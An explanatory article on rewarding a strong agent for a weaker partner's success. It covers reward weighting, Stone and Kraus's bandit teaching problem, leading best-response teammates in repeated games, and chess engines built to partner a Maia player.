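# Training a strong agent on a weaker partner's success

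## What it means to pay a strong agent for a weaker partner's success

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a rule scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make high scores more likely. Usually the score measures what the program achieved on its own, but in some setups it measures what the program achieved together with a less capable partner, or what that partner achieved afterwards. For example, a tutoring model may be scored on a test that its student takes later, or a mathematics model may have to let a weaker model write half of each solution. The more capable party, usually the one being trained, is the strong agent. The other is the weak partner, which can be a model or a person.

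Researchers usually reward a strong agent for a weaker partner's success because they worry about what solo training leaves out. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out that when a model is rewarded only for correct answers, it gets no credit for reasoning that anyone else can follow, so it can become better at solving problems but harder to work with. They give the example of a driving system that outperforms the driver it assists but is still unsafe because the driver cannot anticipate what it will do.

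### Policy, reward, rollout and best response

The agent is the program that acts, and its policy is the rule it uses to pick the next action. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random, but over many attempts it settles on a policy like "on below 70, off above". Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, formally defines the aim as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. "Expected" means averaged over all chance outcomes, and in the setups discussed here, chance often decides who acts next.

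For a language model, each action is the choice of the next token (a word or a piece of one), and a rollout is a complete attempt at a task. On a mathematics problem, the model typically produces several rollouts, a checking program scores each final answer 1 or 0, and the algorithm makes the tokens of the better rollouts more probable. This procedure does not require one model to write the whole rollout, because the checker can score the final answer even if another model wrote some of the tokens.

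In game theory, a best response is the policy that earns the most reward given how the other party actually behaves. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) studies learning agents in the Stag Hunt, a standard two-player game in which each player either hunts or forages. In the paper's version, each player gets 2 if both hunt, a player who forages gets 1 whatever the other does, and a player who hunts alone gets a low reward. If that reward is 0, hunting is the best response to any partner who hunts more than half of the time. If it is −2, the partner has to hunt more than 75% of the time. The right action therefore depends on the partner, and an agent that has only ever played alone has had no chance to learn this.

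### Two moves and a coin

Suppose a strong agent must choose between two moves in a game, and a weak partner may then take over and finish. The two middle columns show the chance of winning, using invented percentages.

| Move | Strong agent plays on | Partner takes over | Average under a fair coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40% | 67.5% |
| B | 85% | 75% | 80% |

A strong agent playing alone should choose A. Move A might open a sharp line that wins by force if every later move is exact, and loses if one is not. If a fair coin decides who continues, B is better by a wide margin. A is no worse as a move, but the weaker partner may now have to play some of the exact moves it requires. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) applied this coin-flip rule before every move of its team chess games.

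The coin can be biased. If the partner takes over with probability q, move A wins 95 − 55q percent of the time and move B wins 85 − 10q percent. The two are equal when q = 10/45, or about 22%. Above that, B is the best response.

The solo loss is what the strong agent gives up by playing the partner-friendly move when no partner is there, which is 95 − 85, or 10 points. The team gain is what the pair gains from that move, which is 80 − 67.5, or 12.5 points, under the fair coin. The solo loss is always 10 points, but the team gain depends on q, the probability that the partner takes over. It equals 45q − 10 points, so it ranges from −10 when the partner never takes over to 35 when the partner always does. A reported team gain therefore means little without the rate at which the partner took over.

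The drop in solo performance is also avoidable. An agent that could tell whether a partner was present could play A when alone and B with a partner, without losing any solo performance. The drop occurs when training with a partner gives the agent one fixed habit that it keeps when working alone. There may also be a third move that wins 95% of the time for the strong agent and 75% for the partner, which would remove the conflict. Only experiments can settle whether real tasks offer many such moves.

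### Three ways to pay

The simplest reward is a single score for what the two parties produce together. West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) brought this idea from chess to language models in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, and Jiao and colleagues give it a compact form. In their version, a strong model and a weaker one write a solution together, with a coin flip deciding who writes each new word. A checker scores the finished text 1 or 0, regardless of who wrote which part. The algorithm then adjusts only the strong model, and only on the words that model wrote. The strong model is therefore penalized for its partner's mistakes, which it cannot prevent directly but can make rarer through the text it writes.

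A designer can also reward the strong agent only for the partner's outcome. This suits teaching, where the strong agent often has the solution from the start, so rewarding it for finding the solution would be pointless. In *Sherpa* (2026), a method for training tutoring models, the reward is the student's success rate after the tutoring conversation minus the same student's success rate without it. Without the subtraction, a teacher would get full reward for students who needed no help. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) uses a finer measure, the probability that the student model assigns to the correct solution after reading the teacher's explanation. Alone, that measure would reward an explanation that merely repeats the solution, so the method adds a second term that penalizes steps the student model would consider improbable if it had seen only the question.

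The third option is a mix:

r = (1 − w) r_own + w r_partner

The strong agent's reward is (1 − w)·r_own + w·r_partner, where r_own is its own result, r_partner is the partner's, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Peysakhovich and Lerer call the weight α, and describe an agent as selfish at 0 and selfless at 1. They warn against values near 1, at which the agent will accept a large loss to give its partner a small gain. The agent will give up c points of its own whenever the partner gains more than c(1 − w)/w. At w = 0.5 the partner has to gain more than c, so the combined total rises. At w = 0.9 the partner only has to gain more than c/9, so the agent will give up nine points to give the partner slightly more than one. Keeping w at 0.5 or below rules out trades that lower the total, and their experiments used only 0 and 0.5.

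The weight a strong agent must place on its partner's reward depends on the game. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) studies games where private and group interests conflict. Agents exchange a fixed share of their rewards, and the method estimates the largest share each can keep while the group still cooperates.

For the two moves above, the three rewards are cases of one formula. Let r_own be the result if the strong agent plays on and r_partner the result if the partner takes over. The reward is then (1 − w) · r_own + w · r_partner, where w plays the same role as the takeover probability q, and B overtakes A at the same value, 10/45. Rewarding only the partner's outcome is the case w = 1. This equivalence holds for a single handoff (a point where control passes from one party to the other). When control passes back and forth many times within a rollout,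 each party repeatedly continues from what the other has just done, and no fixed weight reproduces that effect.

Two language-model studies from February 2026 show how much the outcome of training depends on what r_partner measures. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) cut off a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning 30% to 90% of the way through and had a 3-billion-parameter model finish it. The larger model earned 0.1 for a correct answer of its own and 1.0 if the smaller model answered correctly. Leaving aside a term for formatting, that is a w of about 0.91, well inside the range that looks dangerous from the algebra. Yet the larger model's solo accuracy did not fall on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. It was 77.0%, compared with 76.2% after ordinary training and 71.0% before any training.

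In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) also gave truncated reasoning to other models, but rewarded the first model when these listeners reached the same answer as it had, right or wrong. Average accuracy fell by 3.2 points for one model and 2.2 for another. Adding a bonus for the model's own correct answers did not fix this. One of the two, Qwen3-14B, still scored below its untrained level on three of four benchmarks. It also did worse on the honesty measure that the training was meant to improve, which is how often the model mentions a planted hint that changed its answer. The researchers eventually removed correctness from the reward and taught it in a separate step.

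The most likely explanation for the difference is that both models benefit from a correct answer, so reasoning that helps the weaker model reach one tends to help the stronger model too, whereas models can agree whether or not they are right. The comparison is loose, though, because the tasks differed and the listeners in the second study were about as capable as the model they listened to.

### Frozen partners, learning partners and people

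A frozen partner is a model that does not change while the strong agent trains. This is the easiest case to analyse because the best response stays fixed. But training against a single frozen student risks fitting the tutor to that student's specific mistakes, a limitation that *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), another study of tutoring models, acknowledges in its own method.

When the partner is also learning, its behavior changes during training, partly in response to the strong agent. Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs of learners on the Stag Hunt. Where hunting alone brought a large loss, selfish pairs drifted into foraging, the safe choice. A little doubt about the other player is enough to make foraging look better, and each time one agent forages, the other has more reason to doubt it. Making just one agent value its partner's reward as much as its own worked almost as well as doing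 so for both. That agent kept hunting more readily, so the other learned that hunting was worthwhile. A reward that seems to be about one agent's motives can therefore work mostly by changing what the other agent learns. West and colleagues warn that training both models at once may also lead them to settle on a private code that means nothing to anyone else.

People learn too, but no person can sit through as many rollouts as training takes, so researchers mostly train with a model in the person's place. *The Assistance Dilemma* acknowledges that language models make genuine errors but do not have a human learner's working memory, feelings or developmental misconceptions. A gain measured with simulated students is therefore evidence only about simulated students until someone repeats the test with real ones.

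### Distillation and weak-to-strong supervision

Two better-known methods also pair a strong model with a weak one. Lambert defines distillation as training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so the weak model is the one that changes. West and colleagues describe their own method as reversing those roles. In weak-to-strong supervision, the strong model learns, as it does under a joint reward, but it learns from labels, or judgements of right and wrong, that the weak model supplies.

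For an algebra problem, distillation means that the strong model writes a solution and the weak model learns to imitate it. Under weak-to-strong supervision, the weak model marks the answer, and the strong model learns from the mark even when the mark is wrong. Under a joint reward, the weak model writes some of the solution, and a checker that has the correct answer marks the result. The weak model's limits then affect the result through its work on the problem, but neither model judges whether the result is correct.

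These methods can still overlap. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* rewards a teacher for its effect on a student and uses the teacher's explanations as distillation data. Jiao and colleagues note that weak-to-strong supervision is harder when nobody can follow the strong model's reasoning, so training a strong model to stay understandable to a weaker one could make the weaker one a better supervisor later.

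### Four questions for any such setup

A description of the reward has to include who learns, which result counts and where the score comes from. The two studies of truncated reasoning suggest that "the partner succeeded" can mean that the partner was right or only that it agreed. In some setups, the reward depends on a goal that the strong agent cannot see.

A higher team score does not show what the strong agent does differently from one trained alone. Jiao and colleagues caution that success across handoffs can come from the partner using the strong model's reasoning, but also from division of labour, error correction, or two partly independent attempts at the problem.

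The fair way to measure how much training with a partner hurts the agent's solo performance is to compare the agent with a twin that the same algorithm trained without a partner. A comparison with the untrained model would wrongly attribute damage done by the algorithm itself to cooperation.

The skill may not carry over to other partners. Suppose the weak partner in the two-move example is replaced by a better one who wins 80% of the time from either position. Under the fair coin, move A now wins 87.5% of the time and move B 82.5%, so an agent that learned to play B to help the old partner would lower the new pair's win rate by 5 percentage points.

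## An expert and a learner who share slot-machine winnings

In the two-move example, the strong agent helps by leaving its partner an easier position. A strong agent can also help by changing what its partner knows. *To Teach or not to Teach?* (Stone and Kraus, 2010) studies a small gambling problem where this is the only way to help. The strong agent is an expert, and the weak partner is a learner. The problem is simple enough for the expert to calculate its best plan, so no training is involved.

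### The model

A multi-armed bandit is a slot machine with several arms, each of which pays out at random around its own fixed average. A player who does not know the averages has to choose between the arm that has paid best so far and arms it knows less about.

Stone and Kraus use three arms and two players. In each round, the expert pulls one arm, then the learner pulls one. The expert knows how all three arms pay and can pull any of them. The learner does not know how they pay and can pull only the good arm and the poor arm, which both have lower averages than the best arm. Both players see every payoff. The learner first tries either of its arms that is untried, then always pulls the one with the higher average so far, counting both players' pulls.

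The expert aims to maximize the expected total of both players' winnings over a known number of rounds. This corresponds to a weight of w = 0.5 in the earlier formula.

The expert cannot talk to the learner or reprogram it. Stone and Kraus have in mind a new robot that has to work alongside an old one that still works but that nobody can update. The expert can influence the learner only by pulling the good arm itself, so that the learner sees what it pays. Stone and Kraus call this teaching. An expert playing alone would never pull that arm, since its own arm always pays more on average.

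### A worked example

Suppose the expert's own arm pays 10 on average, the good arm 9 and the poor arm 5. The learner has seen the good arm pay 6 once and the poor arm average 7 over three pulls, so it wrongly prefers the poor arm. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume every later pull pays exactly the arm's true average. The expert has four sensible plans for two rounds.

| Expert's plan | Round 1 | Round 2 | Expert's winnings | Learner's winnings | Total |
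|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own arm twice | 10 + 5 | 10 + 5 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Own arm, then teach | 10 + 5 | 9 + 9 | 19 | 14 | 33 |
| Teach twice | 9 + 9 | 9 + 9 | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Teach, then own arm | 9 + 9 | 10 + 9 | 19 | 18 | 37 |

One demonstration raises the good arm's average from 6 to 7.5, above the poor arm's 7, so the learner switches. The expert loses 1 point and the learner gains 8. With a second demonstration, the expert would lose another point without changing the learner's choice.

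Now suppose the expert's own arm pays 15. The expert gives up 6 points to demonstrate, and the learner gains 4 points in each round when it would otherwise have pulled the poor arm. With one round left, the pair earns 18 points if the expert teaches and 20 if it doesn't. With two rounds left, they earn 42 with teaching and 40 without.

The gain stops growing as the game gets longer, because the learner would eventually discover its mistake without help. Three more pulls of the poor arm would bring its average down to 6, level with the good arm, and a fourth would take it lower. A demonstration therefore saves the learner at most four bad pulls, or 16 points. If the expert's own arm paid more than 25, teaching would not be worthwhile, however long the game.

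### When teaching can pay

Stone and Kraus prove some results that hold whatever the arms' payoff distributions, including that the expert should never pull the poor arm. With one round left, if the expert pulls the poor arm, the pair's expected winnings are at most the poor arm's average plus the good arm's. If the expert pulls its own arm, they are at least that arm's average plus the poor arm's, which is more. In a longer game, pulling the poor arm could also show the learner how poor it is, but a learner who is about to pull that arm will find this out anyway. The proof is harder if the learner currently prefers the good arm. It compares a plan that pulls the poor arm with one in which the expert keeps pulling its own arm until the learner has seen enough payoffs for the expert to copy the original plan from there. The second plan earns more on average whether or not that point arrives.

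The expert should also never demonstrate an arm that the learner is about to pull anyway. Suppose the learner is about to pull the good arm and the expert pulls it first. If the expert had pulled its own arm twice instead, the learner would have made both the demonstrated pull and its own next pull, and the expert could then have followed its original plan one round late. The delay drops the plan's final round, which is worth at most one pull of the expert's arm and one of the good arm. The two pulls of the expert's own arm are worth more than that. For the same reason, the expert should not teach while the learner still has an untried arm.

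This leaves only the case where the learner is about to pull the poor arm by mistake. Stone and Kraus give an exact test for arms that pay either 1 or 0, when one round is left. Let p be an arm's chance of paying 1, n the number of times anyone has pulled it, and m the number of times it has paid. The expert should teach if both of these hold:

(m_good + 1) / (n_good + 1) > m_poor / n_poor

p_own − p_good < p_good × (p_good − p_poor)

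The first condition means a successful demonstration would change the learner's choice. In the second, the left side is the cost of teaching, and the right side is the learner's gain from switching multiplied by the chance that the demonstration succeeds. That chance matters because a demonstration that pays nothing makes the good arm look worse to the learner.

### Computing the plan

With more rounds left, each payoff also affects later choices, so the algorithm works backwards from the end of the game. A state records how often each shared arm has paid, how often the players have pulled it, and how many rounds remain. States with no rounds left are worth 0. For every state with one round left, the algorithm calculates the value of teaching and of not teaching, and stores the larger. It then uses those stored values for the states with two rounds left, and so on. If the learner is about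 to pull the poor arm and the expert does not teach, for example, the value is

p_own + p_poor + p_poor × V(paid) + (1 − p_poor) × V(not paid)

where V(paid) and V(not paid) are the stored values of the two states that can follow.

A game of R rounds has at most 4R⁵ states, so doubling the number of rounds multiplies the work by about 32. In one 15-round game, the algorithm evaluated 81,600 states and found teaching best in only 1,300 of them. Stone and Kraus report that not teaching is usually best in at least 90% of states, even in games where the best first move is to teach.

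For arms whose payoffs follow a bell curve, the researchers have an exact rule for when the expert should teach only in the last round. For longer games, they tried three rules of thumb: never teach, teach whenever the learner is about to choose wrongly, and teach whenever doing so would raise the pair's expected winnings if this were the last round. Each beat the other two in some games.

### More rounds can make teaching worse

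A longer game gives the learner more time to use what it has seen, which often, but not always, makes teaching more attractive. In *Teaching and Leading an Ad Hoc Teammate*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2013) give a case where the expert's best choice switches three times between teaching and not teaching as the number of rounds grows. The expert's arm pays 50% of the time, the good arm 40% and the poor arm 16%. The learner has seen the good arm pay once in three pulls and the poor arm twice in five.

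With one round left, teaching loses 0.1 and gains 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.096, so it is slightly worse than not teaching. Teaching is better with two rounds left (1.354 against 1.32), worse with three or four, and better again from five up to at least sixteen. The change at three rounds is probably because the learner can correct itself. Without help, it has about a 71% chance of seeing the poor arm fail twice in a row. The poor arm's record would then be two in seven, worse than the good arm's one in three, and the learner would switch in round three.

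A demonstration can also do harm. In another of their examples, the expert's arm always pays 2.025, the good arm pays 2 on average but varies widely, and the poor arm pays almost exactly 1. The learner has had lucky results from both of its arms, 3 from the good one and 3.4 from the poor one. With one round left, a demonstration has only a 3.6% chance of changing the learner's choice, but it costs just 0.025 and could gain 1, so it is worth trying. With two rounds left, the learner's next pull of the poor arm will bring that arm's average down to 2.2, and it will then switch unaided. A demonstration would probably pull the good arm's lucky average down as well, and might prevent the switch. Not teaching earns 7.05 over the two rounds, and teaching about 6.8. (The article prints 8.70 and 8.85, the other way round, but two rounds cannot pay more than 8.05 on average, so those figures must be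 errors.)

When the learner has more than two arms, the worst is still never worth demonstrating, but the second-best sometimes is, even if the learner is about to pull the best. Stone and colleagues give an example with two rounds left in which the learner's best two arms pay 10% and 9.5% of the time and its third almost never pays. By luck, the third has the second-best record so far. The learner is about to pull the best arm, which will probably fail to pay, and its record will then fall below the third's. Demonstrating the second-best arm could lift its record above the third's, giving the learner a better arm to pull next.

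### Leading a partner who responds to the last move

In the bandit, the learner is wrong about the arms, but a partner can also hold a team back because of what it expects the expert to do. *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team* (Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein, 2009) studies a repeated game in which both players move at the same time and receive a shared payoff. The partner assumes the expert will repeat its last move and plays the best response to that move.

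| | Partner plays b0 | Partner plays b1 | Partner plays b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert plays a0** | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| **Expert plays a1** | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| **Expert plays a2** | 0 | 33 | 40 |

The players start at a0 and b0, which pays 25 a turn. Neither can improve on this by changing its own move alone, though a2 and b2 would pay 40. If the expert switches directly to a2, the team gets 0 that turn because the partner is still playing b0. The partner then answers with b2, and the team gets 40 from then on. The expert can also go through a1. The team gets 10 on the first turn, when the partner is still playing b0. On the next turn the expert plays a2 and the partner plays b1, which pays 33. After that the team gets 40 a turn.

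The paper defines the cost of a path as its total shortfall from 40 a turn, including the starting turn. The direct path costs 15 + 40 = 55 and the gradual path costs 15 + 30 + 7 = 52, so the gradual path is better. Either path is worth taking only if the game lasts long enough to recover the loss. If only two turns remained after the start, staying put would earn 50, against 43 for the gradual path and 40 for the direct one. With three turns, the gradual path earns the most, at 83, against 80 for the direct path and 75 for staying put.

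The best path also depends on the partner's memory. If the partner responds to the mix of the expert's last three moves, the expert has to repeat each new move before the partner follows. The gradual path then costs 15 + 2 × 30 + 3 × 7 = 96 and the direct one 15 + 2 × 40 = 95, so the expert should jump. (The paper prints 106 for the gradual path, because it counts the starting turn as 25 there instead of 15.)

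When the partner remembers only one move, the best path never needs more steps than the number of moves available to the player with fewer, and an algorithm can find it quickly. If the partner remembers more than one move, the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case efficiently.

Gradual leading can also be the best strategy in games other than the one in this table. Stone and colleagues generated 1,000 random games of each size and gave the partner a one-move memory. An indirect path was best from at least one starting point in 44 of the games with three moves per player and in 928 of those with ten.

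### Known payoffs and a predictable partner

These results assume that the expert knows the payoffs and exactly how its partner will react. The bandit results also assume that it knows how many rounds are left. Barrett and Stone (2011), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork Modeled with Multi-armed Bandits*, drop that last assumption. Their game has no fixed end, and each round counts for a fraction γ of the one before, where γ can represent the chance that the game continues. The expert should still never pull the poor arm or the arm that the learner is about to pull. Their proof that teaching can be the better choice covers only an example with γ of 0.1 or less. This limit comes from the proof's crude comparison between the worst that could follow teaching and the best that could follow not teaching.

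Teaching can still be worthwhile when the learner is not perfectly predictable, as in one of Stone and Kraus's examples, where the learner picked an arm at random 1% of the time. Jarne Ornia (2025), in *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, designs a more capable learner that chooses at each step whether to learn from its own result or the expert's, based on which is more informative about the best arm. It can also infer when the expert should not be trusted. *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2018) studies a pair with no expert. A person and a program both start without knowing the payoffs, and the program suggests which arm the person should pull.

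Larger teams are harder to lead. Agmon and Stone (2012) show in *Leading Ad Hoc Agents in Joint Action Settings with Multiple Teammates* that with several partners, the best combination of moves may be unreachable, so the expert should aim for the best cycle of moves it can reach.

Misjudging a partner can permanently lower a team's payoff. *Modeling Uncertainty in Leading Ad Hoc Teams* (Agmon, Barrett and Stone, 2014) describes a four-player team in which the expert mistakes another leader for a follower. The two leaders' moves clash, and the other two players settle into a cycle that neither leader can break, with an average payoff of 3.5 a turn instead of 20. If the expert thinks there is an 80% chance that the other player is a leader, treating it as one gives an expected long-run payoff of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 16.7 a turn. Treating it as a follower gives 6.8. The paper's algorithm,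 REACT, compares moves in this way, and considers the payoff lost before reaching a cycle only when the long-run payoffs are equal.

Communication can help an expert work with unknown partners. *Communicating with Unknown Teammates* (Barrett, Agmon and colleagues, 2014) allows limited messages in a bandit game and proves that the expert can compute a solution efficiently if it knows which types of partner are possible. In the experiments, the expert also cooperated well with partners that its models described imperfectly. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) extends the problem from a single expert to a group of agents under a designer's control that must work with both known and unknown teammates.

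## Chess engines that share a side with a weak player

Chess has far too many positions for a strong player to calculate its best plan as the bandit expert does, and nobody can predict a weak player's next move with certainty. Hamade and colleagues built three strong chess engines that allow for a weak partner approximately, then played them in team games against teams led by an ordinary strong engine. They started from the familiar problem that players often copy a move a chess engine recommends, then find they cannot follow it up.

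### Leela, Maia and two team formats

The ordinary strong engine is Leela Chess Zero, or Leela for short, an open-source version of the self-taught program AlphaZero. For any position, Leela's neural network produces a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value, which estimates the chance of winning. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses both to explore possible continuations. It repeatedly follows the moves that look best so far, evaluates one new position at the end of the line, and updates its estimates for the moves that led there. The researchers used a small version of the network and limited each search to 1,500 positions. They still put its Elo rating at about 3050, above any human player. (On the Elo scale, a player with a 400-point advantage should score about 91%.)

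The weak partner is Maia, a neural network that predicts which move a human would play. Its developers trained separate versions for different rating levels, using millions of games from the website Lichess. Most of the experiments use Maia 1100, which imitates players rated about 1100, roughly the 20th percentile on the site. Maia plays without search.

Each team consists of a strong engine and a Maia playing the same colour. In the coin-flip format, which the paper calls Stochastic Tag Team, a fair coin decides before every move which of the two plays it, and they cannot consult each other. The other team follows the same rule, and its strong engine, Leela, makes about half of its moves. A strong engine therefore has to withstand Leela as well as allow for Maia.

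The piece-naming format is a popular chess variant called hand and brain. The strong engine is the brain and names a type of piece, such as a knight. Maia is the hand and chooses a move for that type of piece at random from its own probabilities, so the brain cannot predict the exact move. Human experts already adapt to their partners. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he is the brain for a weaker hand, he often picks a move that is objectively worse but suits his partner better.

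### Three ways to allow for a weak partner

The tree-search engine uses Leela's search method with Maia's network instead of Leela's. Maia's policy determines which moves the search explores, and Maia's value determines how promising each new position looks. The engine therefore looks ahead as though everyone in the game, including the opposing Leela, played like Maia. In the piece-naming format, it searches the same way and names the type of piece its chosen move uses.

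The look-ahead engine, which the paper calls the expector, works out what each move is worth given who might play next. In the coin-flip format, there are four possibilities for the next two moves. Two digits can represent them, the first for the opposing team's next move and the second for the engine's own team's, with 1 for a strong engine and 0 for a Maia. The value of a move m is then

value(m) = ¼ × (w(m, 11) + w(m, 10) + w(m, 01) + w(m, 00))

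where w is Leela's estimate of the team's chance of winning after those two moves. The engine simulates both moves with models of the actual players and chooses the m with the highest value. To save time, it compares only five candidate moves and uses a 300-position search for each evaluation.

An invented example shows how this can change the choice of move. The figures are the team's chance of winning.

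| Opponent's next mover, then own team's | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Leela, then strong engine (11) | 60% | 55% |
| Leela, then Maia (10) | 40% | 53% |
| Maia, then strong engine (01) | 70% | 62% |
| Maia, then Maia (00) | 50% | 58% |
| Average | 55% | 57% |

Leela evaluates moves as though strong players will make all the later ones, so it would choose A. The look-ahead engine chooses B.

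In the piece-naming format, the look-ahead engine averages over the moves that Maia might make with each type of piece:

value(p) = sum over moves m of P(m | p) × w(m)

Here P(m | p) is the probability that Maia plays m after the brain names p. Suppose the best knight move wins 70% of the time, but Maia plays it only three times in ten and otherwise plays a knight move that wins 30% of the time. Naming the knight then wins 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 30% = 42% of the time. If every likely rook move wins 50% of the time, the brain should name the rook.

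The fine-tuned engine, which the paper calls attuned, starts as a copy of Leela. The researchers had two identical Leela–Maia teams play 10,000 games against each other and trained Leela's network further on those games. Its value output learned to predict how team games end, and its policy output learned to predict the moves of both Leela and Maia. The researchers made a separate version of the attuned engine for each format.

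Only the fine-tuned engine learns from the team's results, so it comes closest to training with a joint reward. The other two need no training of their own, because they work out a reply from an existing model of the partner. The look-ahead engine also has a large information advantage. In the coin-flip format, it has a model of all three other players, and the researchers treat it as a kind of gold standard.

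### Better in a team, worse alone

The score is the win-share, the percentage of games won, with each draw counting as half a win. Each engine led a team with Maia 1100 against a team of Leela and another Maia 1100. Two Leela-led teams should score 50% against each other, so a score above 50% means the engine is a better team leader than Leela. The last column gives the engine's score against Leela in ordinary chess, with no partners.

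| Team leader | Coin-flip team | Piece-naming team | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Look-ahead | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (coin-flip version), 4.5% (piece-naming version) |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

The standard errors are at most 1.5 points, and at most 0.5 for all the winning team scores. The piece-naming version of the look-ahead engine has no solo score because it outputs only a type of piece.

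All three engines lead teams better than Leela does, even though they lose heavily to Leela one-on-one. The most extreme case is the tree-search engine, which leads the best team in the piece-naming format but scores only 0.5% against Leela, a deficit of roughly 900 rating points by the Elo formula.

The last row of the table shows that a second Maia is a terrible team leader in both formats, even though it is as similar to the partner as possible. This rules out the explanation that Leela is simply too strong or too unlike Maia to work with it, because almost any weaker leader would then do better.

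In the terms of the two-move example, the look-ahead engine has a solo loss of 36 points and a team gain of 16.5. The tree-search engine has a solo loss of 49.5 points and a team gain of 6.5 in the coin-flip format. A larger solo loss therefore does not bring a larger team gain, at least across different designs.

Some of the engines' weakness when playing alone also has little to do with cooperation. The look-ahead engine evaluates positions with a much shallower search than Leela's, which probably makes it weaker in any format. The fine-tuned engine lost strength partly because it learned to predict Maia's moves. When the researchers left those moves out of the training and used 40,000 games, the engine scored 36.5% alone against Leela, about 24 points more than the standard version. Its team score in the coin-flip format fell by only 3 points, to 52%. The researchers had expected this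 version to be the better partner too, and suspect that including some of Maia's moves in the policy helps the search predict them. They did not train a copy of Leela on ordinary games for the same time, so it is unknown how much strength fine-tuning itself removes.

The team margins, on the other hand, are probably too small. The researchers played every sequence of coin flips twice, with the teams swapping colours. Some sequences favour one colour so strongly that it wins whichever team plays it. Each team then gets one win, which pulls the score towards 50%, so the advantage in games that the teams could influence must be larger than the table shows.

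Leela fails as a team leader because it judges a move by what a strong player would do next. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, found the same problem in a different kind of team. They paired a Maia that imitates players rated 1900 with a version of Leela that doesn't search, and a third program chose between their moves whenever they disagreed. The two players were about equally strong, scoring 40% and 35% alone against the engine Stockfish. With a stronger Stockfish choosing between them, the team scored about 48%. Letting that Stockfish search much deeper raised the team's score to only 50%, although it would have scored 94% playing by itself. With a program that had learned from game results which player to trust, the team scored 54%, even though that program didn't see the suggested moves.

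That advantage disappeared when the two players were less equal. With a somewhat stronger Leela, the trained program helped less than Stockfish did, and with still stronger versions, neither program improved on Leela playing alone. Hamade and colleagues' teams are far more unequal than any of these, but their rules force the strong engine to share control, whereas Shoresh and Loewenstein's team could have let Leela play every move.

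### Helping a partner and tricking an opponent

To find out where the gains came from, Hamade and colleagues measured the loss of each move in the coin-flip games. A move's loss is how many percentage points it takes off its team's chance of winning, as estimated by a separate copy of Leela. A perfect move has a loss of zero.

| Team leader | Leader's extra loss per move, compared with Leela | Partner's saving per move, compared with the opposing Maia | Net gain |
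|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| Look-ahead | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

The look-ahead engine lost more points per move than Leela (1.37 against 1.16), but its Maia partner lost fewer than Leela's (3.37 against 4.21). Both partners are the same program, so the difference must come from the positions they face. It was largest when the side to move was close to winning, because a weak player then has the most to lose.

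A strong engine can create this difference by leaving easier positions for its partner, which the researchers call helping, or harder ones for the Maia on the other team, which they call tricking. They measured tricking on the opposing Maia's next move, and helping on the partner's next move, one turn later. They also looked for indirect effects, which arise earlier in the game and show up even when no strong engine has made either of the last two moves.

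The researchers compared what happened after a strong engine's move with what happened after a move by that engine's own Maia partner. Comparing the two teams directly would be misleading because the winning team reaches different positions. If the opposing Maia lost 5 points on average after the strong engine's moves and 4 after its partner's, the tricking effect would be 1. The helping effect is calculated the same way, but it measures the reduction in the partner's loss. For indirect effects, the researchers compared the two Maias with each other.

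| Effect, in points of loss per move | Tree search | Look-ahead | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking | 0.54 (Leela −0.03) | 1.38 (Leela −0.27) | 0.25 (Leela −0.01) |
| Helping, after a reply by the opposing Maia | 0.36 (Leela 0.26) | 0.61 (Leela 0.30) | 0.21 (Leela 0.34) |
| Helping, after a reply by the opposing Leela | 0.46 (Leela 0.15) | 1.88 (Leela 0.12) | 0.25 (Leela 0.20) |
| Indirect | 0.56 | −0.18 | 0.37 |

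The figures in brackets are for the Leela that led the opposing team in the same games. All three new engines tricked the opposing Maia, and Leela did not. The fine-tuned engine gave its partner no more immediate help than Leela gave its own. The look-ahead engine helped its partner a great deal, but mainly when the opposing Leela was due to reply. The researchers think the engine tended to set a trap instead when the opposing Maia was due to reply.

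The look-ahead engine had no beneficial indirect effect, which makes sense for a program that considers only the next two moves. For the tree-search and fine-tuned engines, indirect effects mattered more than traps. Another analysis put different strong engines in the same positions and measured Maia's loss on the next move. In positions reached by the tree-search engine's team, Maia lost 4.85 points after that engine's move and 4.50 after Leela's, a difference of 0.35. In positions reached by Leela's own team, Maia lost 3.60 points after Leela's move. Most of the opposing Maia's extra loss therefore came from the positions that the tree-search engine steered towards, rather than from its last move.

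The researchers also built two variants of the look-ahead engine to compare helping and tricking more directly. The helping variant assumes that Leela will always make the opponent's reply, so it gains nothing by setting a trap. In the invented example above, it would use only the first two rows, which average 50% for A and 54% for B, and choose B. The tricking variant looks only as far as the opponent's reply and assumes strong play afterwards. It would average the first and third rows, which gives 65% for A and 58.5% for B, and choose A, even though A is the worse move for its partner.

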